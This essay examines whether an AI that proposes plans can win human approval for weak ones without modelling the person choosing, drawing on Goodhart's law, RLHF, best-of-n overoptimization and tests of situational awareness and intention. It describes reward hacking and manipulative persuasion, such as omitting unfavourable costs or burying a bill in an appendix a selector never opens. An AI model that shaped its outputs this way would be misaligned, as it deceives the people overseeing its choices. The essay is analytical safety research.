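# Does approval-seeking persuasion require an AI that models its human selector?

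## What are regressional and adversarial Goodhart?

A city official asks an AI system for twenty plans to ease traffic in the centre, reads them all, picks the one that sounds best, and takes it to the council. The AI system is the *proposer*, which writes the options, and the official is the *selector*, who chooses among them. A committee could also be the selector. The official wants shorter journeys at a bearable cost, and a plan's *merit* is how well it would achieve this. She cannot observe merit, because nobody has carried out any of the plans yet. She can only judge how good each one looks on the page, which depends partly on merit and partly on other things, such as a confident tone, a vivid opening, or a cost table that omits an unfavourable year. A plan's *appeal* is everything besides merit that raises its chance of approval.

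Appeal, such as a pleasant writing style, does harm only when it makes a plan win that would have lost on merit. This can happen in two ways. In the first, which AI safety researchers call *regressional Goodhart*, nobody is trying to exploit the official. The twenty drafts vary in merit and in appeal, so when she picks the best-looking one, she gets some misleading appeal along with the merit. In the second, which they usually think of as *adversarial Goodhart*, the proposer models the official as fond of trams and unlikely to open an appendix, and writes to exploit those weaknesses. Whether an AI system can be dangerously persuasive without doing this matters in practice, because one serious proposal for using very capable AI relies on people choosing among its plans.

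### A design in which people choose

That proposal is the open agency model, which Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, set out in 2023. He contrasts it with an older picture of advanced AI as a single agent that holds its own goals, makes plans nobody else can read, and acts on them. An open agency divides these jobs between people and separate systems. People supply goals as prompts, and generative models produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics, which may also be AI systems, compare the plans and help people select one. Other systems then carry it out in small steps under budgets and monitoring. In Drexler's example of travel planning, the system suggests itineraries, and the bounded task at the end is making the reservations. In a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, he writes that "choice is a human function".

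The design assigns roles but does not limit the capability of the models that fill them. Drexler warns against assuming that dividing the labour also divides the competence, since arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, extends the pattern to superintelligent-level capability in every role. The design therefore does not guarantee that the proposer will be unable to work out who is reading its proposals.

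He does give reasons why a proposer might have little information about its selector. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he recommends applying fixed models to a series of problems, so that each decision is made without knowledge of earlier ones. He also expects training to supply task-relevant information but often leave out general circumstances. He presents these as obstacles to collusion between AI systems, but they would also limit what a proposer could learn about its selector. They are sensible engineering habits, but a developer in a hurry could drop them.

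Two points in Drexler's essays bear more directly on persuasion. First, he remarks that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This is reasonable advice, but it favors plans that are explained well, and a bad plan can be explained well. Second, he concedes in *Role Architectures* that when AI systems produce appealing results, people are encouraged to spread those systems, which creates an incentive to affect the world "even without intent or planning". He compares this with the breeding of domesticated species, which gave people corn and also tobacco. The comparison concerns selection among whole systems over time, whereas the official is selecting among twenty drafts in one afternoon. But it shows that appeal can accumulate without any mind aiming for it, since a tobacco plant has no model of the smoker.

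### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone uses it for control. It is now more often quoted as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines them more fully. In the paper's setting, a *regulator* has a goal *G* but cannot act on it directly. The regulator instead acts on a metric *M*, admitting only states of the world in which *M* passes some threshold. In the official's case, *G* is a plan's merit and *M* is how good the plan looks to her.

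**Regressional Goodhart** is the simplest of the four. Selecting on a proxy selects for the goal and also for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The model is one line:

*M* = *G* + noise

A plan with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but it probably also benefited from noise, so its merit is predictably lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since any inexact metric diverges from the goal at the high end. It is also fairly mild in this form. High-scoring plans are still better on average than the rest, so an official who picks the most appealing plan does better than one who picks at random, though she should expect the plan to be worse than it looked. How much worse depends on how widely merit and appeal vary and on how many drafts she reads. The equation holds whatever the source of the noise, so if draft fourteen happens to sound sure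 of itself, chance variation in sampling is enough to explain it.

Some readers doubt that regressional Goodhart deserves the name. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that in the plain regressional case the measure was decent but imperfect before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. The essay favors reserving the term for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. The dispute is partly about words, but it separates two easily confused complaints. One is that the selected option is worse than it looks, which is true of every choice made on incomplete evidence. The other, more serious complaint is that the measure has stopped tracking merit, and the one-line model does not produce that failure.

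**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection picks cases so extreme that the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. An official who judges ordinary plans well may misjudge one more polished than any she has read.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speed to choose where to build windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

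**Adversarial Goodhart** brings in a second party: an agent with goals different from the regulator's causes the collapse. The sharpest version in the paper, which its authors connect with Campbell's law (the rule that social indicators attract corruption once decisions hang on them), runs on two equations:

*M*<sub>R</sub> = *G*<sub>R</sub> + *X*
*M*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub> · *X*

The first is the regulator's metric, merit plus some extra factor *X*, which for the official is appeal. The second is the rule by which the agent filters what it offers. Suppose that the proposer favours one construction firm, and let *G*<sub>A</sub> be how much more work a draft steers to that firm than the average draft does, with appeal also measured relative to the average. The proposer hands over the drafts for which *G*<sub>A</sub> multiplied by appeal is high, which happens when both numbers are above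 average or both are below. If the two vary independently and symmetrically before this filtering, an auditor who averaged over the whole batch would find no tilt towards the firm. But the attractive drafts in the batch are the ones that favour the firm, so the official creates the tilt herself when she chooses by appeal.

### Does the adversary have to know its selector?

The general definition requires an agent with a different goal, but it does not require that the agent represent the selector. Nor do the equations, in which every term is a property of the drafts or a party's valuation of them, and no symbol stands for what the official believes or is weak on. A proposer would need some way to tell attractive drafts from dull ones. It could use a model of the official, or perhaps a stylistic habit left over from training.

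The finer print is less permissive. Of the sub-cases that Manheim and Garrabrant define, two do mention knowledge. In adversarial misalignment the agent applies its pressure "knowing" that the regulator will select on the metric, and in the Campbell's law case it picks its own filter after seeing the regulator's. Even there, the agent knows a metric, which is less than knowing a person. (How much has to be inside a system before it counts as modelling someone is a hard question of its own.)

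The remaining sub-cases, the cobra effects, carry no such condition. They take their name from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. Here the regulator changes what the agent is after, by means of an incentive:

new goal = old goal + *M*<sub>R</sub>

In the normal cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked and changes it. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects among options, but its selection pressure worsens the regressional effect or triggers an extremal one. The definition doesn't require the agent to know about the incentive, although the breeders in the story knew about the bounty.

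The claim that approval-seeking persuasion requires an AI that models its selector needs its own evidence, because it does not follow from the definition of adversarial Goodhart.

Regressional and adversarial Goodhart also don't cover every case. They leave out extremal effects. A less obvious gap is a proposer whose drafts all lean towards appeal because earlier training rewarded appeal, but which has no rival goal and no model of this official. The lean is systematic, so it isn't noise in the sense of the one-line model, and "adversary" seems a strong word for such a proposer. The non-causal cobra effect comes closest, although the taxonomy classifies that as adversarial.

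The categories also overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is very broad, and that the taxonomy defines it by agents but defines the regressional and extremal variants by statistics, which makes it hard to show that the list is complete or that its categories are mutually exclusive. David Manheim replied beneath the essay that he and Garrabrant had called the adversarial case less clear than the others. He added that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If that is right, one bad transport plan can be both adversarial and regressional, because the first term describes who caused the damage and the second describes how it happened. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead classifies the causes under the three headings in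 its title.

### How approval gets into a proposer

The incentive in the cobra equation has a counterpart in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method of training a language model on people's preferences between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a second model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the second gives its answers higher scores.

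The second model is the *reward model*. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, *r*, and developers fit those numbers to the human choices by this rule:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

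The rule records only which answer won, not why. Lambert notes that the winning answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Some early projects had people rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training still reduced each rating to a win or a loss. If raters preferred an answer for its confident tone, the reward model learns to give confident tone a higher score, and that score does not separate merit from appeal. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a usual pattern in which high proxy reward goes together with real quality early in training, and later failures rarely look like a breakdown because the model learns to look good under evaluation.

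*Best-of-n selection* uses the same ratings but doesn't change the model. Someone draws *n* outputs from the model, and a person or a reward model keeps the one with the highest rating. The official with her twenty plans is doing best-of-n with *n* = 20. If she comes back tomorrow, the proposer will write from the same distribution as today. RLHF instead trains the model on the ratings, so its later drafts contain more of whatever was rated highly. If raters have a weakness for a confident tone, best-of-n only makes a confident draft more likely to be chosen, while RLHF makes the model write more of them.

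This difference fits a distinction in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026), which splits the complaint that automated research systems lack taste into two faults. A fault of *generative* taste lies in the candidates a system produces before anyone scores them, while a fault of *evaluative* taste is the gap between the score and true quality. In best-of-n, the official's susceptibility to tone remains an evaluative fault. RLHF can carry it over into the generation of candidates, even if the proposer has no opinion about her.

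A proposer that did have such opinions would probably owe some of them to *situational awareness*: a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including the fact that someone judges its outputs and that the judgements may shape its training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks the ability into self-knowledge, recognition of surroundings such as a test as opposed to real use, and the capacity to act on both. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) arranges it in five levels:

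1. The system identifies itself as an AI.
2. It tells different contexts apart.
3. It understands its own training and reward signals.
4. It reasons about what its outputs will do to its own future.
5. It predicts its own behaviour.

Only the third and fourth levels would give a proposer reason to care what a selector rewards, and they would not tell it much about any particular selector. A model can understand that people grade its answers without knowing anything about this official and her trams.

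*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the published evidence, classes the findings on models' situational awareness as conflicted. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 report models that describe their own training or recognise an evaluation, but a model may recognise a public benchmark because it has memorised it, and may describe its own behaviour by repeating learned phrases. Phuong and colleagues ran tests in 2025 that the review rates as methodologically strong, and the models failed them.

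## Can selection alone make a weak proposal win?

Suppose that the proposer is a frozen model that has no information about the official. Nobody retrains it between requests, it keeps no record of her earlier choices, and it would write the same drafts for any other reader. This time she asks for sixteen plans and takes the one she rates highest. If a weak plan wins, neither a rival goal nor insight into her character can explain it.

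### What the winning rating is made of

Write *V* for a plan's merit, *X* for its appeal and *U* for her rating:

*U* = *V* + *X*

This is the one-line regressional model again, with appeal in the place of noise. Measure merit and appeal from the average draft, so that an ordinary plan scores zero on both, and suppose that the two vary independently and follow normal distributions. The expected merit of a plan with rating *u* is then

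E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · cov(*V*, *U*) / var(*U*) = *u* · var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*))

The first equality is the ordinary regression line for two normal variables. The second holds when *V* and *X* are independent, because the covariance of merit and rating is then var(*V*). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the same identity in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and interpret it as dividing the effect of selection between merit and noise in proportion to their variances.

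If merit and appeal each have a variance of 1, ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan has an expected rating of about 2.50, half from merit and half from appeal. If the official could see merit directly and chose by that alone, the winning plan's expected merit would be 1.77 instead of 1.25.

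Now make her easier to impress, and raise the variance of appeal to 4. The winner looks much better than before and is worse.

| Best of 16 | Appeal variance 1 | Appeal variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rating of the winner | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Expected merit | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| Expected appeal | 1.25 | 3.16 |
| Merit if she chose by merit alone | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Chance that the winner has below-average merit | 6% | 20% |

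In the bottom row, a plan worse than the average draft wins about one time in seventeen, even with independent, well-behaved noise, and one time in five if appeal varies twice as widely as merit. More drafts raise the winner's expected merit, but slowly. With equal variances, the winner among a thousand has an expected merit of 2.29.

In this model, selecting harder never makes the official worse off, because expected merit is a fixed positive fraction of the rating, so it rises whenever the rating does.

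### When the errors favour weak plans

Decision analysts know a related effect as the optimizer's curse. When someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example in which the damage is much worse than in the table above. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the bad actions will typically be over $90, and the chance that a bad action is chosen is about 90 per cent.

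Unlike with the official's sixteen drafts, the size of the error now depends on the kind of option. A plan with a clear budget and a known precedent is easy to judge, but a vague plan for a new kind of interchange might strike her as brilliant or mad. If she reads enough vague plans, one will strike her as brilliant.

Merit and appeal may also pull against each other directly. If they are correlated, the fraction of the rating that is merit becomes

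(var(*V*) + cov(*V*, *X*)) / var(*U*)

If the variance of appeal stays at 4 and the correlation is −0.5, the numerator is zero and the official's rating carries no information about merit. At −0.75 the fraction is negative, and the highest-rated of sixteen plans has an expected merit of −0.62, so she would do better to pick a plan at random. A frozen proposer could produce such a correlation without intending to. Candid plans list their costs, which puts readers off, so a draft that happens to omit the unfavourable year is both worse and more attractive.

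In one model from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a selector that accepts only options with *U* above some threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, the effect on expected merit depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. If merit and error are independent and the error has light tails (a normal distribution is light enough), expected merit grows without limit, provided that merit itself has no upper bound. If the error has heavy tails, thinning out more slowly than any exponential curve, and merit has sufficiently lighter ones, the accepted options pass the threshold because of error, and their expected merit falls back to that of an average option. The paper calls this result catastrophic Goodhart, though the outcome is no worse than choosing at random.

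The reason is that the tails of the distributions determine how a high total is most likely to arise. With two standard normal variables, a total of 6 made of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as one made of 6 and 0, so high totals come from options that are fairly good on both counts. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two moderately high ones, and if only appeal has heavy tails, the extreme value is always appeal.

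Kwa and colleagues then checked some actual reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. These results are mildly reassuring about two small reward models of that period, but they are weak evidence about people, whose errors in judging plans might well have heavier tails.

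Light-tailed errors are not enough unless they are also independent of merit, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. Merit has variance 1. The rating error has variance 4 for mediocre plans, those within one standard deviation of average, and the selector judges all other plans perfectly. Her errors are unbiased and light-tailed at every level of merit, and she is more accurate than in the right-hand column of the table, where the error has variance 4 throughout. Yet expected merit no longer grows without limit as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as zero, but working the example through gives 1, the top of the mediocre range. Growth stops because only mediocre plans can be overrated, and at ratings above 5 they outnumber outstanding plans by more than ten thousand to one.

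A serious objection to putting persuasion into this framework is that deliberate manipulation does not behave like independent noise. An expert who judges ordinary proposals well may be completely unreliable on a proposal designed to mislead her, and her error is largest where the author had most to hide. The theorem about light tails therefore does not apply to an adversary. This objection seems right, and it limits what anyone should conclude from the table. But the error can also depend on merit without a manipulator. In Arbital's example and in the counterexample just given, the dependence comes entirely from which options are hard to judge.

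### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in the GPT-3 era. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then selected answers by the small model's score and had the large model score each selected answer. The large model's score, which they call gold reward, stands in for merit here. As selection grew stronger, the small model's score kept rising, while gold reward rose and then fell.

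For best-of-*n* the curve has a simple form. Let *d* be the square root of the distance between the distribution of winners and the distribution of unselected answers (a measure defined below). Then

gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

The constant α controls the early gains and β controls the later losses, so gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data up to *n* = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with a different formula that also bent downwards.

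Under the regression formula, normal and independent noise can't make gold reward fall, so the decline must have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data but not for very long answers. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and merit. The two accounts are compatible, and neither involves an adversary. Gao and colleagues say they do not expect adversarial effects in their results, because the models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies, and they warn that their curves may fail for models that are.

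*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in newer systems, using ordinary best-of-*n* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A variant that uses the reward model's estimates more cautiously keeps improving as *n* grows. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge the method by how often its choice wins a head-to-head comparison, which is closer to how developers train reward models. Best-of-*n* can still fail in the same way by that standard, but they prove that a modified version avoids the failure.

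The most detailed explanation is close to the optimizer's curse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*n* as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, that correct answers score higher on average, and that the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few samples the averages decide the race, and selection helps. With many samples the spread decides it, and in the limit a wrong answer always wins. The leads change hands at roughly

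*n*\* = exp( (μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / 2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)² )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. The number is very sensitive to its inputs. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a gap of 2 between the means, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. Halve the gap and it comes at about 7, although the approximation is crude for numbers that small.

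To test this on real scores, Yano and colleagues took 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming, and scored them with several reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, a combination that makes heavy selection favor wrong answers. The responses came from a dataset published in 2024, and most of the reward models appeared in 2025, so the models that wrote the wrong answers had no information about the later reward models that scored those answers highly.

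That is a very clear case of blind selection. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is very different from a persuasive traffic plan, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. The selector in all of these experiments was also software with its own oddities.

### How far a single choice can reach

Blind selection can find only what the generator already produces. Suppose that one draft in a million contains an argument that would completely bypass this official's judgement. If she reads sixteen drafts, the chance that she sees it is at most sixteen in a million. In general, an output that appears with probability *p* in a single draw appears at least once in *n* draws with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most *n* times *p*. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this factor of *n* to bound how far best-of-*n* can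 move a model's output.

The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Rank every draft the model could write by its rating, and let *q* be the fraction that lie below a given draft. Best-of-*n* makes that draft *n* · *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely as it was in a single draw. The average of the logarithm of this factor, taken over the winners, is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

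If drafts tie, the true value can only be smaller than the formula gives. For *n* = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), so selection has made a typical winner about six times as likely as it was before. Because the formula grows with the logarithm of *n*, each additional nat takes more drafts than the last. OpenAI says in a post that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, and concludes that best-of-*n* suits only small amounts of optimization.

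Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this distance to bound how much selection can gain. If merit is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method of selection with a KL of *K* can raise average merit by more than σ√(2*K*). For the best of sixteen, the bound is 1.92. An official who chose by merit alone would reach 1.77, so another method with the same KL could do only slightly better. The argument depends only on the distribution of merit, so the same bound applies to appeal. With an appeal variance of 4, no official choosing the best of sixteen could raise average appeal by more than 3.83, however much appeal swayed her.

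Aouad and colleagues prove a second limit, set by the amount of data used to train the grader. With a reward model trained on *M* comparisons, the achievable gain in merit grows only like the square root of log *M*, however strong the selection. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human, training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The predicted curve fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest grader.

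Picking one plan out of *n* reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits about the person choosing, so the official's choice among sixteen reveals at most four bits about her, as much as the answers to four yes-or-no questions. The frozen proposer doesn't receive even those bits, since nobody tells it which plan won.

All of these limits are relative to the generator. If its ordinary drafts are already highly persuasive, perhaps because it was trained on human ratings, the best of sixteen will be even more persuasive.

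### Selecting from the winner's descendants

These limits no longer hold once a winner shapes the next batch. Suppose that the official asks for sixteen variations on the winning plan, picks the best, and repeats the process with each new winner, for ten rounds in all. Suppose too that each set of variations differs from its parent as widely as the first drafts differed from their average. With the variance of appeal at 4, every round adds 0.79 to expected merit and 3.16 to expected appeal. After ten rounds, the plan has an expected appeal of 31.6, nearly sixteen standard deviations above the first drafts' average, and the official has read only 160 variations. No feasible number of drafts in a single round would produce such a plan. Real variations would stop yielding such gains well before that point, so the figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

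Information about the official also accumulates. Ten choices can carry up to forty bits, enough to single out one possibility among a trillion. If she likes trams, each new plan will have more of them, even though nobody has written down her preference. The proposer remains frozen, but the draft she keeps sending back records her taste. Drexler's advice to run fixed models would prevent this only if people also refrained from pasting old winners into new prompts.

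The effects of reinforcement learning accumulate in a similar way. Gao and colleagues observe that best-of-*n* searches close to the original model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced. In their runs, the KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Evolution is a much older example of this procedure, and a reader's comment beneath the Arbital entry likens picking the best of *n* to an evolutionary search. Bee orchids and other members of the genus *Ophrys* show how effective such a search can be. Their flowers look and feel something like a female bee, and their scent closely matches the one that females of a particular species use to attract males. The flowers offer no nectar, but a male lands, tries to mate with one, and leaves with pollen stuck to him, which he carries to the next flower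 that deceives him.

An orchid can deceive male bees even though it has no nervous system and no beliefs about them. Its ancestors varied slightly in scent and shape, and the plants that males visited more often left more seed. Over many generations, the bees' choices produced a close chemical match to what the males' senses respond to. Deception can therefore be finely tuned to a receiver that the deceiver does not represent, at least in any sense that requires a mind.

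The analogy has limits. Selection needed a very long time and a great many bees to tune the orchid, and the result fits the typical male of a species, not any individual. A given kind of *Ophrys* usually attracts males of only one or a few species, and it can't adjust to a bee that responds to a different scent.

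## What counts as modelling the person who chooses?

An orchid attracts bees, but nobody thinks it models them. A language model is harder to judge because it was trained on a lot of text about officials and might have something like a model of the official who is choosing. We should define what counts as such a model before asking whether persuasion requires one.

Suppose the official hates overspending, and the plan on her desk opens with a firm promise that the scheme will cost less than last year's roadworks. At least four different proposers could have written that sentence.

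A proposer with a *fixed habit* sounds confident about everything, including money. It would make the same promise to an official who wanted the grandest scheme in the country. The promise suits this official by luck, or because earlier raters liked confidence.

A *cue-conditioned policy* promises savings when the request contains certain cues, such as the word "budget" or a finance department's letterhead. It doesn't have to represent the official. It may simply associate the letterhead with promises of savings, as it might associate "Dear Sir" with "Yours faithfully".

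A proposer with a *predictive selector model* internally estimates how the selector would rate a draft and uses that estimate to choose what to write. It has learned that promises of savings raise her ratings, but not why.

A proposer with a *causal selector model* represents the states of mind behind the selector's ratings, such as her memory of a tram line that overran and her dread of explaining a second overrun when the council is close to its borrowing limit. The proposer can use this model to plan what to say. It might ask which project she has in mind, give the one figure that would calm her, and leave out the maintenance bill that would alarm her again.

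Only the predictive and causal proposers have a *selector model*, meaning that they internally represent what a selector believes, wants or rewards and use that representation to choose their output. The boundary between predictive proposers and cue-based policies is blurred, because a policy with enough cues starts to look like a prediction. The practical difference is that a predictive model can score a kind of draft it has never produced before, whereas a cue only triggers a stock response.

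Psychologists have a related vocabulary. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand what others do in terms of their mental states, and Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, divide it into three kinds:

- *Associative* theory of mind maps cues about mental states to predictions of behaviour.
- *Causal* theory of mind understands mental states as causes of behaviour.
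- *Planning* theory of mind uses that causal understanding, during an interaction, to plan interventions on someone's mental states.

They illustrate the gap between prediction and causal understanding with a classic test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. A child can answer correctly by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. Their example of planning is persuading someone to go vegan. A good persuader would first find out whether the person cares about animals, the environment or cooking, and then choose the argument.

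The predictive proposer has associative theory of mind. A cue-conditioned policy also has it, in a loose sense, if its cues concern the official's state of mind. The proposer that asks about the tram line and withholds the maintenance bill has planning theory of mind. A system could also have causal understanding and never use it this way. For example, it could explain the official's anxieties accurately to a colleague and then write the official the same draft as everyone else.

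### Knowing that someone is judging

Situational awareness should be rated separately from how well a system models its selector, because it concerns the system's own position. A system can know three things that matter for persuasion: that someone judges its outputs, what this particular selector favours, and that the judgement affects its own training or use.

An AI can have high situational awareness without modelling its selector. If it has complete information about its own training but none about the official, it cannot tailor its writing to her, and may keep using the confident tone it uses for everybody.

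The reverse is just as easy to imagine. Suppose a user asks a model for a chapter of a novel in which a consultant talks a stingy mayor into building a tram line. To write it well, the model may track what the mayor fears, what he has misunderstood, and which remark will move him. It can do this without representing the fact that someone will grade the chapter. A much simpler case is a marketing program that predicts which subject line will get a customer to open an email, using a model of the customer but no model of itself.

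The scales are linked in one respect, since a system can't know what this selector favours without representing something about her. But it can know what she favours without using that knowledge. For example, a proposer might answer "she hates overspending" when asked, but still write the same drafts if it believed the opposite.

### Changing one belief

That last example suggests testing whether the proposer's drafts change when only its beliefs about the official change, while the request, the letterhead and the available plans stay the same. Then changing something that causes her attitude shows whether the proposer understands the causes of her choices or only predicts them.

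| Proposer | It learns that she no longer minds cost | It learns only that the council has raised its borrowing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Still promises savings | Still promises savings |
| Cue-conditioned policy | Still promises savings while the letterhead stays the same | Still promises savings |
| Predictive selector model | Drops the promise | Keeps it, unless such news has gone with different ratings before |
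| Causal selector model | Drops the promise | Drops it, if it traces her worry to the limit |

The idea is close to the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, if Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, she intends them to grow. Ward and colleagues give a subjective version, which depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, and a behavioural version, which depends only on whether the agent acts differently once someone fixes the outcome. They prove that the two versions coincide for an agent that acts optimally under every such intervention and changes its action only when the change is strictly better for it.

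Their test varies the outcome and the belief-change test varies what the proposer believes about the official, so the two can give different answers. If the promise of savings disappears when she is guaranteed to approve whatever she reads, winning approval was at least part of the promise's purpose. The second test shows whether the proposer's model of her affects what it writes. Even an entirely honest proposer should pass the belief-change test, because cheap plans really are better for someone with little money. Testing whether the proposer uses its model of her to make a plan more appealing at the expense of merit requires changing a belief that bears on her approval but not on her purposes. For example, one could tell the proposer that she never opens appendices and check whether it moves the maintenance bill into one.

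The obvious way to change a language model's belief is to add a sentence to the prompt, but that sentence can also affect the response in other ways. Ward and colleagues had this problem when they tried their test on GPT-4. The test worked well in one case. A user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so one purpose of the first reply was apparently to get the user help. In another case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. The added sentence probably just triggered a refusal, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to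 make explosives.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by conveying the same belief in several forms, or by supplying facts from which the proposer has to infer it. They can also train the proposer to hold the belief, as some of the experiments on beliefs about graders do. Or they can find the internal activity that seems to represent "she is cost-averse", alter it, and check whether the drafts change to match. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) identifies a risk of circularity here, because requiring an agent to adapt sensibly after such an edit comes close to assuming that it already had a causal model.

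A failed test is also ambiguous, because the proposer may not have acquired the new belief, or may treat savings as worth mentioning to anyone.

Despite these difficulties, reading the drafts is still not a safe way to tell the four proposers apart. The opening sentence about the roadworks fits all four, and a thousand more drafts to the same official would too, because nothing that separates the proposers has varied. Ward and colleagues discuss a clear example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. An agent trained there ran to the right and collected the coin every time it finished a level, as if it wanted the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level.

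Varying the conditions helps, but it doesn't settle the question. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, a model did far worse when it had to discover its target's mental states than when the experimenters supplied them. They interpret this as a sign of associative theory of mind, but caution that behaviour does not identify a specific mechanism. Weak multi-step planning, limited working memory or an awkward conversation partner could have produced the same gap.

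### Do any theorems require a selector model?

Three bodies of theory look as though they might prove mathematically that every successful persuader must model its target. Such a proof would make the test unnecessary.

The oldest answer is the *good regulator theorem*, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970 with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, any that is also as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy that keeps its structure. The original theorem assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and that the mappings are deterministic.

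In the official's case, the system is the range of officials who might read the plan, the regulator is the proposer's choice of pitch, and the outcome is the verdict. The theorem's assumption of perfect knowledge fails here, because no proposer sees an official's whole state of mind. Its use of "good" is also odd, because a proposer whose plans every official rejects would count as good for making the verdict perfectly predictable. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports existing complaints that the theorem defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof does not clearly establish its main claim.

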